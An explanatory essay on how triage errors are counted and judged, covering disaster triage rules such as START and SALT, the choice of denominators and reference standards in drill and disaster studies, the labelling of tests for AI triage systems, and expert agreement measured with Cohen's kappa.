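# Evaluating AI judgment when errors in different directions carry different costs

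## Triage and its two kinds of error

Triage is the sorting of people by how urgently they need care. Nurses do it when patients arrive at an emergency department, dispatchers do it when they decide which ambulance runs with lights and sirens, and rescuers do it at the site of a train crash or a bombing. Any of them can underestimate or overestimate how urgent a case is. A nurse can leave a patient with a heart attack in the waiting room, or put a patient with heartburn in the last free resuscitation bay. The two errors cause different harms, usually to different people.

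In many judgments, a mistake in one direction is worse than a mistake in the other, and AI systems now make some of these judgments, including triage decisions. Testing such a system means counting its mistakes in each direction and deciding how bad each count is. Researchers in emergency medicine have worked on both problems for decades, almost always with human judges. Their work has produced useful methods, but also considerable confusion about what the resulting percentages mean.

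### One patient at a time, or all of them at once

Emergency departments use triage to decide which patients are seen first. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least). The nurse assigns level 1 to patients who need a lifesaving intervention now and level 2 to others in a high-risk situation. The nurse sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5 by how many kinds of resource (blood tests, scans, a drip) they will probably need, and checks their vital signs for anything that should move them to a more urgent level.

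Acuity is the urgency level a case deserves. On this scale it depends only on the patient, so a level 2 patient remains level 2 even when they have to wait in a corridor. Nurses in crowded departments had drifted into assigning levels according to how many beds were free, and the handbook's latest edition drops wording that had encouraged this.

That works as long as the staff will get to everyone eventually. In a disaster with far more casualties than rescuers, they won't, or not in time. *Mass Casualty Triage* (2008), by a US expert committee, describes how rescuers then shift from seeking the best outcome for each patient to seeking the best outcome for the greatest number. Moskop and Iserson write in *Triage in Medicine* that triage systems place a high value on saving each life, but rarely an absolute one. Many systems direct rescuers to withhold life-sustaining treatment from someone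 whose chances are too low, or whose treatment would use up resources that several others need.

The right decision about a casualty can depend on who else needs treatment. Someone with a barely survivable head injury gets a full surgical team on an ordinary day but may get only pain relief after a bombing. The committee makes the same point about ambulances, noting that treating 30 victims with 4 ambulances is a different problem from treating them with 16.

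### How START works

Rescuers at a disaster have no time to weigh all this for each person, so they follow a rule. The best-known is START (Simple Triage and Rapid Treatment). According to StatPearls, a medical reference work, staff at Hoag Hospital and the Newport Beach Fire Department in California developed it in 1983 for rescuers with basic first-aid skills, and it is the most widely used disaster triage rule in the United States. The training handout *Triage* allows 30 seconds or less per casualty. The rescuer follows the steps in a fixed order and stops at the first one that determines the casualty's colour.

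1. Call out to everyone who can walk and send them to a marked spot. They are green. People who can get up and walk on command have enough blood reaching the brain to understand the command, and are probably in no immediate danger.
2. Go to the nearest person still lying there and check for breathing. If there is none, open the airway. A casualty who still does not breathe is black. One who starts to breathe is red.
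3. Count the breaths of anyone who was already breathing. More than 30 a minute is red, because fast breathing is an early sign of shock.
4. Feel for a pulse at the wrist, or press on a fingernail and watch the colour come back. No pulse, or a wait of more than two seconds, is red.
5. Give a simple command, such as "squeeze my hand". A casualty who cannot follow it is red.
6. Everyone left is yellow.

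The colours tell the next rescuers what to do. CHEMM's *START Adult Triage Algorithm*, a US government guide, gives their meanings roughly as follows.

| Colour | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Immediate | Needs medical attention within minutes, an hour at most, to survive |
| Yellow | Delayed | Serious, perhaps life-threatening, but unlikely to get much worse for several hours |
| Green | Minor | Relatively minor injuries, unlikely to get worse for days |
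| Black | Expectant | Unlikely to survive, given the injuries and the care available |

START is deliberately crude. It sorts people by their condition during that half-minute, so a man who is bleeding internally but can still walk is tagged green. Rescuers are supposed to come back and check him again. START also does not account for the number of casualties or ambulances, even though scarcity is the reason for disaster triage.

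The 2008 committee proposed a rule called SALT (sort, assess, lifesaving interventions, treatment and/or transport). Rescuers ask casualties first to walk and then to wave. They examine those who can do neither or are bleeding heavily before the others, and carry out quick lifesaving steps before choosing a tag. SALT also has a grey category for people unlikely to survive with the resources at hand, whom rescuers reassess when more help arrives.

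### Four cells and two rates

To count errors, a researcher compares the category the rescuer chose for each casualty with the category in the reference standard, which is whatever a study treats as the right answer. Getting the right answer is a serious problem, but we can assume for now that researchers have it.

Under-triage means assigning a case less urgency than the reference standard does, and over-triage means assigning it more. With only two urgency categories, comparing the assigned category with the reference category gives four possible outcomes.

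| | Truly urgent | Truly not urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as urgent | A: correct | B: over-triage |
| Treated as not urgent | C: under-triage | D: correct |

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that the judge recognises as urgent, or A / (A + C). Specificity is the share of truly non-urgent cases that the judge recognises as non-urgent, or D / (B + D). Neither is much use alone. For example, a rescuer who tags everybody red has a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of zero.

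With three or more categories, any tag below the true one is still under-triage, and any tag above it is still over-triage. But a tag can now be wrong by one or more steps, and there is more than one sensible way to add up the errors.

### A drill at Frankfurt airport

On 9 October 2010, rescue services in Frankfurt staged a collision between two aircraft on an unfinished runway, with 530 actors as the injured and 29 dummies as the dead. Ellebrecht and Latasch (2011), in *Vorsichtung durch Rettungsassistenten auf der Großübung SOGRO MANV 500*, analysed how 25 paramedics trained in START triage tagged the casualties. Each actor carried a card with a breathing rate, pulse, capillary refill time (the fingernail test) and state of consciousness. The organisers had set these values beforehand, so each actor had a correct triage colour. The analysis covers 520 of the actors. It excludes ten whose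 tags went missing or could not be matched to a role, and the dummies, because tagging a dummy black doesn't test skill.

| True colour | Tagged red | Tagged yellow | Tagged green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 93 | 4 | 1 | 98 |
| Yellow | 40 | 100 | 24 | 164 |
| Green | 7 | 20 | 231 | 258 |
| Total | 140 | 124 | 256 | 520 |

The correct tags lie on the diagonal and total 424 (93 + 100 + 231) out of 520. Most people would quote the resulting accuracy, 81.5%. The tag was too high in 67 of the 96 errors (40 + 7 + 20) and too low in the other 29 (4 + 1 + 24). If those two totals were swapped, accuracy would still be 81.5%, but more than twice as many people would wait longer than they should.

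If red counts as "urgent" and the other two colours as "not urgent", the paramedics found 93 of the 98 urgent casualties, a sensitivity of 95%. The five they missed all had vital signs indicating immediate danger of death, and one of them went with the walking wounded.

In the other direction, they tagged 47 people red who were actually yellow (40) or green (7). The over-triage rate depends on which denominator is used with the 47.

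| Errors counted | Divided by | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|
| 47 wrongly tagged red | 422 casualties who were not red | 11% |
| 47 wrongly tagged red | 140 casualties tagged red | 34% |
| 67 tagged too high, in any category | 520 casualties | 13% |

All three percentages are correct and useful, but they measure different things. The 11% is the chance that a person who can wait gets a red tag. It equals one minus the specificity and is the closest of the three to a measure of the paramedics' judgment. The 34% is the share of patients in the red treatment area who did not need to be there yet, which is what a surgeon working there would notice. The 13% covers the whole drill, including 20 green casualties who were tagged yellow and so took no places in the red area.

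The under-triage rate also depends on how it is calculated. The five missed red casualties are 5% of the 98 who were truly red, but only 1.3% of the 380 who were given another colour. All 29 downward errors are 6% of the 520 casualties.

The gap between 11% and 34% also depends on how many casualties are truly red. Suppose the same paramedics see the same 422 people who are not red and make the same 47 mistakes with them, but there are only 20 truly red casualties, of whom they find 19. Over-triage stays at 11% as a share of those who were not red but rises to 71% (47 out of 66) as a share of red tags, even though the paramedics' judgment is no worse.

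The gap was wider in a real disaster. *Accuracy of Triage Systems in Disasters and Mass Casualty Incidents* (Bazyar, Farrokhi and colleagues, 2022) reports the results of START after a train crash in California. Rescuers gave a red tag to every casualty who needed one. Specificity for red was 77%, but so few casualties needed a red tag that only one red tag in eleven was right. Over-triage into red was therefore about 23% when measured as a share of the casualties who didn't need a red tag, and 91% when measured as a share of the red tags given.

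The two kinds of error in the Frankfurt table also had different causes, which the table doesn't show. Ellebrecht and Latasch trace much of the over-triage to habit. On an ordinary shift, a badly injured patient gets top priority even when not about to die, and many of the paramedics seem to have kept working that way instead of following START. The under-triage came mostly from following START, whose first step is to tag green anyone who can walk. Four paramedics handled the 252 casualties who could walk and tagged 246 of them green, when only 224 should have been. More training in START might well reduce the over-triage but would do nothing for the under-triage, which is a good reason to keep the two counts separate.

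### What studies divide by

Readers who see "30% over-triage" reported for a triage method therefore need to find out what the researchers divided by, because there is no standard denominator. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage*, a simulation with Swedish and US trauma records, divides over-triage by all patients with minor injuries. *The Ten Second Triage Tool*, a 2026 field test of a newer rule in the UK, divides by all casualties and gets 13% over-triage and 6% under-triage. Those figures match Frankfurt's for all categories, and that comparison is at least arithmetically fair. Comparing the 13% with Frankfurt's 34%, which has a different denominator, would make the newer rule look like a huge improvement.

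Hospital trauma studies often, and reasonably, calculate over-triage as a share of the patients who got the high-priority response. *Precision of field triage in patients brought to a trauma centre* calls one minus specificity the "classical" definition of over-triage but does not use it. Calculating specificity requires a hospital to count everyone with a minor injury for whom it did not call the trauma team. That group is large and hard to define, and almost nobody in it was ever a candidate for the team. Including them all would bring the over-triage rate close to zero.

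The over-triage rate depends heavily on the denominator. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* (Buljo, Thorsen and Geisner, 2026) covers 2,508 patients in one hospital's trauma registry. The national criteria for calling a trauma team flagged 1,802 of them, and 1,462 of those were not severely injured, an over-triage rate of 81%. Dividing the same 1,462 by the 2,124 registry patients without severe injuries gives 69%. But the registry leaves out most people with minor injuries unless a trauma team met them, so the 69% would drop if the hospital widened the entry rules, even if no triage decisions changed. The 81% is therefore less misleading for this kind of data. It still depends on how common severe injuries are, which makes it hard to compare between hospitals, and an official limit on over-triage means little unless it specifies the denominator.

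Under-triage gets less attention here, and the wrong denominator can do more harm because it makes missed emergencies look rare. *Merger of two dispatch centres* reports 4.6% under-triage at a centre that handled 27,886 ambulance missions. The researchers divided the missed serious cases by all the missions that dispatchers had given a lower priority, most of them correctly. The centre's sensitivity was 86%, so 14% of the serious cases went out at too low a priority, three times the reported rate. *Assessing the appropriateness of helicopter emergency medical services for non-traumatic emergencies*, a 2026 study from rural Japan, similarly divides the number of patients who should have had a helicopter by the number who went by road alone.

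Dividing by all patients can also make triage look safer than it is. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) applied one definition of mistriage to 5.3 million emergency visits in California and found under-triage in 3.3% of visits and over-triage in 28.9%. Yet the triage levels nurses assigned identified only 66% of critically ill patients. Critically ill patients are a small part of all visits, so missing a third of them adds little to the under-triage rate.

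Studies also differ in what they count in the numerator. Frankfurt had no black category, but most drills do, and researchers have to decide where it belongs on the scale. *Accuracy of triage systems for mass casualty incidents in live simulations* (Marcussen et al., 2023), a Danish review of 15 exercises, puts it at the bottom, so a red casualty with a black tag counts as under-triage and a black casualty with a green tag counts as over-triage. This is sensible, but it makes the counting awkward. For one New York drill, the review's supplement gives 14 over-triaged and 28 under-triaged casualties, from a table that contains only 29 errors. Thirteen of the over-triaged casualties appear in both counts, so the correct figure for under-triage is 15. The supplement also divides by 130 casualties, although the table covers 101. The published under-triage rate is therefore 22%, when it should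 be 15%. Readers can check this because the reviewers printed the full table, which is a good reason to always print it.

Studies of AI systems have the same problem. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a review from October 2026, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2%. The reviewers suspect that the 2% is so low partly because that study counted only under-triage that could do harm. A ranking of the tools by these rates would partly reflect how each study defined under-triage.

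Even with every denominator reported, it is hard to say whether the Frankfurt paramedics did well. Some of their errors came from following START, so it is unclear what should count as the right answer. They sent 47 people to the red area too early and missed five who belonged there, so judging them also requires knowing how much harm each kind of error does. The 5% under-triage rate is hard to trust because it rests on those five people on one day, and individual paramedics' error rates ranged from zero to 60%. Two more misses would have raised the under-triage rate to 7%.

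## What triage studies count as the right answer

The organisers of the Frankfurt drill knew that exactly 98 of their casualties were red because they had written the casualty cards. With real casualties, researchers have to work out afterwards who was truly urgent. Some look at who died. Others use an injury severity score, the treatment people received, admission to intensive care, or an expert panel's agreed definition of each colour. These reference standards often disagree about the same patient, and this alone can make a triage rule look safe in one study and dangerous in another.

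### Scripted tags in drills

Most of the evidence on START comes from drills and paper exercises, in which the designers fix the right tags in advance. *METASTART* (Franc, Kirkland and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of 32 studies, most of them simulations. On average, people using START gave 73% of casualties the right tag, 14% a tag that was too high and 10% one that was too low. (The figures don't add up to 100% because fewer studies reported errors than accuracy.) Accuracy was highest for green casualties, at 87%, and lowest for yellow ones, at 66%. It ranged from 27% to 99% across individual studies.

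Franc and colleagues conclude that START may not be accurate enough to rely on. But 22 of the 32 studies did not state their reference standard, and the rest mostly used expert opinion. Wisnesky, Kirkland and colleagues reviewed the same studies in *A Qualitative Assessment of Studies Evaluating the Classification Accuracy of Personnel* (2022) and asked future researchers to report their reference standard properly. Franc and colleagues also note that most of the studies tested whether people assign tags consistently, and usually not whether the tags predict who needs treatment. The 73% therefore mainly measures how well people apply START.

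Scripted tags are convenient because every casualty has one before the drill begins. But if the designers assign each tag by applying START to the vital signs on the card, a paramedic who follows START perfectly scores 100%, even if START would send the wrong people to surgery first. The Frankfurt organisers partly avoided this problem by giving some walking casualties a more urgent colour than START's first step would.

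Wisnesky and colleagues describe an Italian trial in which 400 nonprofessional first responders, some with last-minute training in START, sorted 30 casualties on paper. The trained group got 94% of the tags right and the others 60%. The researchers then counted "preventable deaths" from wrong tags, 91 in the trained group and 458 in the other. Those totals are meaningful only if the scripted answer key correctly predicts who would die without prompt care, which an exercise on paper can't show.

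The field test in *The Ten Second Triage Tool* has a similar limitation. Police officers, firefighters and ambulance staff took turns sorting the same 37 casualties (33 actors and four manikins). They tagged 80.3% correctly with the new rule, which requires no measurements. Ambulance staff tagged 79.3% correctly with an older National Health Service tool that uses measured vital signs. This one-point difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. With the new rule, correct tags ranged from 26 of the 37 (70%) to 33 (89%). Two teams drawn from all three services scored 89% and 76%.

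Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret. The researchers set the right tags themselves, and they describe doing so separately for each tool. For the older tool they used the vital signs they would expect with each injury, and for the new one they used the injury and how the casualty presented, for example walking, talking or not breathing. Each percentage therefore measures how well responders followed that tool, and two tools that put different people first could both score 80%. At least four of the seven researchers had also written the paper that introduced the new tool, and Franc and colleagues warn of bias when the people who study a triage tool also write the answers. The speed result doesn't depend on the answers. Teams needed about 10 seconds per casualty with the new tool, compared with 40 when ambulance staff used the older tool on its own.

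### Death

Death is a useful standard for judging disaster triage because it is easy to verify and preventing it is the main purpose of triage. Researchers usually record deaths until patients leave hospital or for a fixed period such as 30 days. But treatment changes the outcome. If a paramedic gives a red tag to a woman who is bleeding to death and surgeons save her, researchers who use death as the standard have to count her tag as over-triage. This happens more often when the hospital is better.

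In *Paediatric major incident triage*, Malik, Chernbumroong and colleagues (2021) analysed the records of 4,962 injured children from the trauma registry for England and Wales. By an expert definition, described below, 1,343 needed urgent intervention, such as a breathing tube or surgery to stop bleeding, but only 19 of those 1,343 died. A study that used death as the standard would count the other 1,324 as not needing a red tag.

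Using death as the standard also classes the wrong people as urgent. Of the 53 children who died, 31 belonged in the "dead" or "expectant" categories, which rescuers in a disaster deliberately do not treat first. The standard also leaves out every harm short of death, such as the loss of a leg that surgeons could have saved.

The outcome a study treats as the right answer can change the triage rule itself. *The Use of the Shock Index to Classify Patients* (Jerome, Savage and Pietrosanu, 2025) examined the shock index, which is heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure, in 8,650 trauma patients in Alberta. Earlier researchers had found that a cut-off of 1.10 best predicted death within 24 hours. The 2025 study found that a cut-off of 0.72 best predicted who would receive urgent lifesaving treatment, though it identified only 53% of those patients. A cut-off of 1.00 identified 19%, so the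 1.10 cut-off would have missed more than four in five of the patients triage is supposed to find.

### Injury severity

Trauma researchers usually call a patient severely injured if their Injury Severity Score is above 15. *Accuracy of pre-hospital triage tools for major trauma* (Gianola, Castellini and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 15 studies, 13 of which used this standard. To calculate the score, trained coders grade each injury from 1 to 6, then add the squares of the worst grades from the three worst-injured regions of the body. A patient with a single grade 4 injury scores 16 and so counts as severely injured.

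Coders need scans, operation notes and sometimes a post-mortem report to work out the score. *An economic evaluation of triage tools for patients with suspected severe injuries* notes that this can't be done until doctors have diagnosed and treated the patient. The score has one advantage over using death as the measure, because a badly torn liver gets the same grade whether or not the surgeon saves the patient.

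But the score measures damage to the body, and damage is only loosely related to need. Some severe injuries require little more than observation, while a wound to one artery can require surgery at once. Kahn, Schultz and Miller (2009), in *Does START triage work?*, considered the score for their study of a train crash and rejected it, because it was unclear what a patient with a score of 16 needs that a patient with 15 does not. (Nobody can actually score 15, which is not a sum of three squares, but the objection works just as well with 14.)

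The children in Malik and colleagues' registry show how loose the relationship is.

| | Needed urgent intervention | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score above 15 | 849 | 768 | 1,617 |
| Severity score 15 or below | 494 | 2,851 | 3,345 |
| Total | 1,343 | 3,619 | 4,962 |

A rescuer who knew every child's score at the roadside and gave a red tag to every child who scored above 15 would be perfect by the usual trauma standard. But those tags would go to only 63% of the children who needed urgent intervention (849 of 1,343), and nearly half of them would go to children who didn't need it.

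### Treatment received and intensive care

Since a red tag is meant to get someone treated quickly, many researchers use urgent treatment as the standard. They list lifesaving procedures, set a time limit, and check hospital records to see whether each patient received one of the procedures in time. The answer is settled within hours of the patient's arrival, though researchers may not collect it until years later.

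Records show what treatment patients received, which may not be what they needed. Jerome and colleagues had to assume that every procedure in their registry was necessary, and they acknowledge that doctors in a disaster could have withheld or postponed some of them. The opposite error is also possible, because someone who needed an operation and never got one looks like a patient who could wait. The tag can also influence the treatment. If a red tag brings a full trauma team to the bedside, the team may be quicker to insert a breathing tube, and the tube then makes the red tag look correct.

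Researchers also have to choose the list and the time limit. Malik and colleagues criticise an older list for counting patients who had received more than a litre of fluid to keep up their blood pressure, because doctors now tend to give blood instead. Kahn and colleagues allowed six hours for urgent treatment, while *Simple triage algorithm and rapid treatment* allowed twelve. A patient who went to surgery after nine hours could therefore count as truly red only under the twelve-hour limit.

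Admission to intensive care is easier to look up than a list of procedures, but it depends on the hospital's habits and on how many beds are free, which is few after a disaster. In Malik and colleagues' data, 60% of the children who needed urgent intervention went to intensive care. The other 40% would count as non-urgent by this standard. Gianola and colleagues report on a trauma score called MGAP, which combines the cause of injury with the patient's consciousness, age and blood pressure. In two studies it missed 9% and 12% of the patients who died. In another study, with a cut-off one point lower, it missed 74% of the patients who went to intensive care. The studies covered different patients, so the difference in standard may not explain the whole gap.

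A related standard is whether the emergency department sent the patient home. *Comparison between simple triage and rapid treatment and Taiwan Triage and Acuity* covers 105 people who came to a hospital after an earthquake, and gives START a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 55% for predicting discharge. Sensitivity here is the share of the 85 discharged patients whom START recognised. For finding urgent patients, the two figures swap, and sensitivity is only 55%, because START recognised 11 of the 20 people whom the hospital did not send home.

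### An expert definition of each colour

By the early 2010s, researchers had several triage systems but no agreed description of the patients who belonged in each category. E. Brooke Lerner and colleagues argued in *A Consensus-based Gold Standard for the Evaluation of Mass Casualty Triage Systems* (2014) that without one, nobody could calculate sensitivity and specificity or compare the accuracy of different systems. If one research team defines red patients as those who died and another as those who had surgery, their results may differ for reasons unrelated to the triage.

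The organisers recruited 13 experts through their own contacts and those contacts' suggestions. They first interviewed experts, none of whom knew what the others had answered, and stopped after six interviews because they were hearing the same themes again. They used the interviews to draft possible criteria for each category. They then ran a modified Delphi survey, in which experts vote in rounds and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds. Experts could add, remove or change criteria in the early rounds, and the organisers required at least 80% agreement at the end. Twelve experts voted in each of the first two rounds and all 13 in the third. By then agreement was above 90% on every criterion except one, which the panel settled with an email vote.

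The definitions rest mostly on what happened to the patient. For injuries, a patient belongs in the immediate category (red) if at least one of the following is true, in the version that Malik and colleagues used:

- Staff performed an advanced airway procedure, such as inserting a breathing tube, before arrival or within four hours of it.
- The patient arrived with uncontrolled bleeding.
- Surgeons operated on the head, neck or torso within four hours, for a neurological or vascular injury or to control bleeding.
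- Surgeons operated within four hours to save a limb that had no pulse below the injury.
- Staff inserted a chest tube within two hours.
- Staff gave drugs to raise the blood pressure through a drip within two hours.
- The patient's heart stopped on the way to hospital or within four hours of arrival.
- Staff cut through burnt skin to relieve pressure within two hours.

This is clearly better than a single outcome such as death, because a patient whom surgeons save still counts as urgent and a patient beyond help has a separate category. But it shares the weakness of any standard based on the treatment people received, and researchers still have to interpret it. For instance, registries may not record "uncontrolled bleeding". Malik and colleagues added two signs of it for children, a large dose of fluid or any need for blood products within an hour of arrival. Jerome and colleagues counted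 four or more units of blood within 24 hours.

Thirteen people found through the organisers' own networks could also share the same mistakes, and a vote wouldn't reveal those mistakes. Lerner and at least two co-authors had earlier helped write the proposal for SALT, one of the systems that researchers later tested against the new standard.

*Comparing the Accuracy of Mass Casualty Triage Systems in a Pediatric Population*, by Heffernan, Lerner and colleagues, reports one of the first such tests. An ambulance worker watched the triage of 115 patients under 18 at a children's trauma hospital in Milwaukee County, Wisconsin, and noted everything needed to categorise each patient under four systems. The researchers later used hospital records to assign each patient the category that the expert definitions required.

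| System | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| JumpSTART (START for children) | 57% | 39% | 4% |
| CareFlight | 56% | 39% | 5% |
| Triage Sieve | 56% | 39% | 5% |

SALT came first, but with only 115 patients the differences could easily be due to chance. The pattern of errors is more informative. Over-triage was somewhat more common than under-triage in the START drills, but in this study under-triage was at least five times as common. The most frequent error under every system was labeling a child "minimal" (green) instead of "delayed" (yellow). All four systems include an early check of whether the casualty can walk, so many of these were probably children who could walk but still needed hospital treatment. Heffernan and colleagues call the amount of under-triage unacceptable. That seems too harsh a verdict on disaster triage, since the children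 were ordinary emergency patients and few of the errors may have involved anyone in immediate danger.

### The same patients under different standards

Comparing two studies can't fully isolate the effect of the standard, because the patients differ too. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by judging the same triage decisions against three standards. The Battlefield Casualty Drills Triage Sieve, which British soldiers use, was the best-performing rule in their study. It gave a red tag to about 3,100 of the 4,962 children. The last column below is calculated from that total and the published sensitivities.

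| Who counts as urgent | Children | Share who got a red tag | Red tags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed urgent intervention | 1,343 | 76% | 67% |
| Severity score above 15 | 1,617 | 74% | 62% |
| Died | 53 | 94% | 98% |

The children and their tags are the same in every row, but the rule missed about one urgent child in four by the first standard and about one in eighteen by the last. Someone could truthfully defend the rule by citing a sensitivity of 94% or criticize it by reporting that 98% of its red tags were wrong.

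Lin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Simple triage and rapid treatment protocol*, found an even sharper contrast in 47 train crash patients whom hospital nurses had tagged with START on arrival. Judged against a consensus-based standard, 29 tags were right, 2 were too high and 16, about a third, were too low. The same tags had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 97.8% when judged against admission to intensive care or death in the emergency department.

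Both results are correct. The specificity implies that only one or two patients died or went to intensive care. The nurses recognised them, as well as everyone the consensus standard classed as immediate. The 16 under-triaged patients were therefore evidently people who should have had a yellow tag but got a green one, as with most of the errors in Milwaukee. Whether that is a serious failure depends on how much the extra wait would harm them.

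Changing the standard can affect tools' scores more than their rankings. The battlefield rule had the highest sensitivity of the eleven that Malik and colleagues tested, whichever of the three standards they used. Fuller, Baird and colleagues (2026) found in *Major Trauma Triage Study (MATTS)* that the same four tools performed best whether they used a consensus definition or the severity score. But researchers can't assume that rankings will always hold. Donofrio, Shaban and colleagues compared outcome standards for children directly in *Comparison of Outcome Tools Used to Test Mass-Casualty Algorithms* and found them inconsistent with one another.

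### Trauma registries and real disasters

Drills mostly show how well people apply a rule. To test the rule itself, researchers can have a computer apply it to the vital signs in a trauma registry and compare the result with what happened to the patients. *Accuracy of prehospital triage systems for mass casualty incidents* (Marcussen, Bräuner and colleagues, 2022) pooled studies of this kind, comparing two rules at a time and using only studies that had tested both. In the studies that tested START and Triage Sieve, START identified 58% of critically injured patients and Triage Sieve identified 35%. In the studies that tested START and a military version of the sieve, START identified 44% and the military version 49%. In the drills, by contrast, people using START gave 80% of red casualties the right tag.

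The registry figures are probably closer to the true number of urgent patients START misses, but a registry doesn't represent a disaster well. Malik and colleagues had no record of which children could walk, so they assumed none could, which removes START's first step. They also had to exclude two-thirds of the children because vital signs were missing, and those children were nearly three times as likely to die as the ones they kept.

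Researchers rarely check triage systems after real disasters. Wisnesky and colleagues cite one check that used data on 208 victims of the London bombings of 7 July 2005. The three triage systems it tested performed identically. Each put only half of the critically injured victims in its highest priority category, but put no one else there.

Kahn and colleagues studied a head-on collision between a freight train and a commuter train in California on 23 April 2002. The paramedics were unusually well prepared because a county-wide disaster drill was due to start nearby about an hour later. The researchers counted patients as truly red if they received one of a list of emergency treatments at the scene or within six hours of reaching hospital. Patients who received none of these treatments but stayed in hospital for at least 24 hours counted as yellow, and everyone else counted as green.

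| True colour | Tagged red | Tagged yellow | Tagged green | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Yellow | 14 | 9 | 3 | 26 |
| Green | 6 | 59 | 55 | 120 |
| Total | 22 | 68 | 58 | 148 |

Of the 148 tags, 66 (45%) were right, compared with about 78% in an earlier START drill in New York. The tag was too urgent for 79 patients and not urgent enough for three. The tags ranked patients better than this accuracy suggests. When two patients had different outcomes, the one with the more serious outcome had an 81% chance of getting the more urgent tag.

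Some of the over-triage came from paramedics who departed from START. Seven people got a yellow or red tag even though hospital and ambulance notes describe them as walking at the scene. Paramedics also seem to have treated people strapped to backboards as unable to walk, including 22 who turned out to be green. Some of the over-triage probably also came from the standard. START gives a yellow tag to someone who can't walk but is otherwise stable, whereas Kahn and colleagues required a day in hospital for yellow. A passenger with a broken ankle who went home that evening would be yellow by START and green by the standard, even if nobody made a mistake.

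The under-triage is doubtful too. All three patients stayed in hospital for more than a day, but none needed resource-intensive treatment. Of the two truly red patients, one died on arrival at hospital and the other about six weeks later. If the standard had been death within 30 days, only one of the 148 patients would have counted as urgent.

The results for START differ greatly. Percentages here are shares of all casualties. *Simple triage algorithm and rapid treatment* covers 100 trauma patients, and the percentages for it come from Bazyar and colleagues.

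| Study | Who applied START | Standard | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franc and colleagues | Mostly people in drills | Mostly unstated or expert opinion | 14% | 10% |
| *Simple triage algorithm and rapid treatment* | Researchers, from patient charts | Treatment within 12 hours | 12% | 33% |
| Kahn and colleagues | Paramedics after a train crash | Treatment within 6 hours, or a day in hospital | 53% | 2% |
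| Lin and colleagues | Nurses after a train crash | Consensus-based definition | 4% | 34% |

START's errors were almost all over-triage after one train crash and almost all under-triage after the other. The patients and the people applying the rule also differed, so nobody can say how much of this contrast is due to the standard. But quoting only one of these rows would give a badly misleading account of START.

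### Choosing labels for tests of AI systems

When researchers test an AI triage system on hospital records, the easiest label to get is the urgency level that the nurse recorded. Comparing the system's answers with that label measures how often it agrees with nurses, which helps predict how much it would change a department's routine, but can't show that it is better than nurses. In the study of California emergency visits, nurses missed a third of critically ill patients. A system that copied those nurses exactly would score 100% despite missing the same patients, and one that caught some of them would score lower for doing so.

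Later outcomes such as emergency surgery or death can reveal the nurses' mistakes, but they depend on the care patients received. If a nurse put someone first and prompt treatment prevented an emergency, an AI system that also put that person first would appear to have raised a false alarm. Outcomes can also depend on things nobody could have known at the time. Two patients may arrive with identical symptoms and vital signs, and an artery may burst in one of them an hour later. A perfect score is therefore impossible, and a missed case isn't always evidence of bad judgment.

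A panel of experts can read the same notes as the AI system, without knowing how the case ended, and decide how urgent the patient was. Their rating is the best label for judging the decision itself, although the experts may share a mistaken belief. The panel also has to use its own judgment. If the test's designers write short cases to fit a guideline and take the answers from it, the test is another drill with scripted tags, and a model that has memorised the guideline will do well even if the guideline is wrong.

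Researchers with access to full hospital records can judge the same AI decisions against the nurse's level, the outcome and a panel's verdict, much as Malik and colleagues did with their three standards. Readers could then see whether the patients a system under-triaged came to harm or had merely been given a more urgent level by a nurse.

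## When experts disagree about the right answer

Experts who read the same notes often disagree about how urgent a patient is. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed five emergency physicians a message about someone with unequal pupils after a head injury. Some people's pupils are always slightly unequal, but the difference can also be a sign of bleeding inside the skull. The physicians' answers ranged from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

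Much disagreement of this sort is about facts. Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, trace it to two causes. Experts make mistakes, for example by skimming the message, and better experts or more of them would help with that. The message may also leave out something they need to know, such as whether the pupils were already unequal before the injury, and having more physicians read the same message wouldn't supply the missing information.

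Experts can also agree on all the facts and want different things. *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on steering language models with written instructions, includes a case in which a thief and the person who tried to stop the thief both need treatment, and the thief is more seriously injured. Two medics could agree about every wound and still disagree about whom to treat first.

Experts can disagree about how likely a condition is or about how much risk justifies acting, and the two are hard to tell apart when experts only name an urgency level. Two physicians might both estimate a 3% chance that a patient's unequal pupils are caused by a brain bleed, but only one might think that 3% justifies a night in the emergency department. Researchers who see only "emergency" and "stay at home" could easily conclude that one physician knows less than the other. Asking each expert for a probability as well as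 an urgency level would help separate the two kinds of disagreement.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers need to measure disagreement before deciding what to do about it. The obvious measure, the share of cases on which two experts agree, can be high even when they rarely agree on difficult cases. For example, if two doctors sort the same 100 cases and 90 are easy, they could agree on 90% of the cases while disagreeing on all 10 difficult ones.

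| | Second doctor: urgent | Second doctor: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: urgent | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| First doctor: not urgent | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose two doctors each label 10 of 100 cases urgent, and their labels agree on 90 cases. If each had picked 10 urgent cases at random, they would still have agreed on about 82 (1 that both call urgent and 81 that neither does). Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (90 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

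Kappa depends on the mix of cases. If both doctors called half the cases urgent and still agreed on 90, they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance, and kappa would be 0.80. A low kappa may therefore mean that urgent cases are rare in the test, and readers need the full table to check whether they are.

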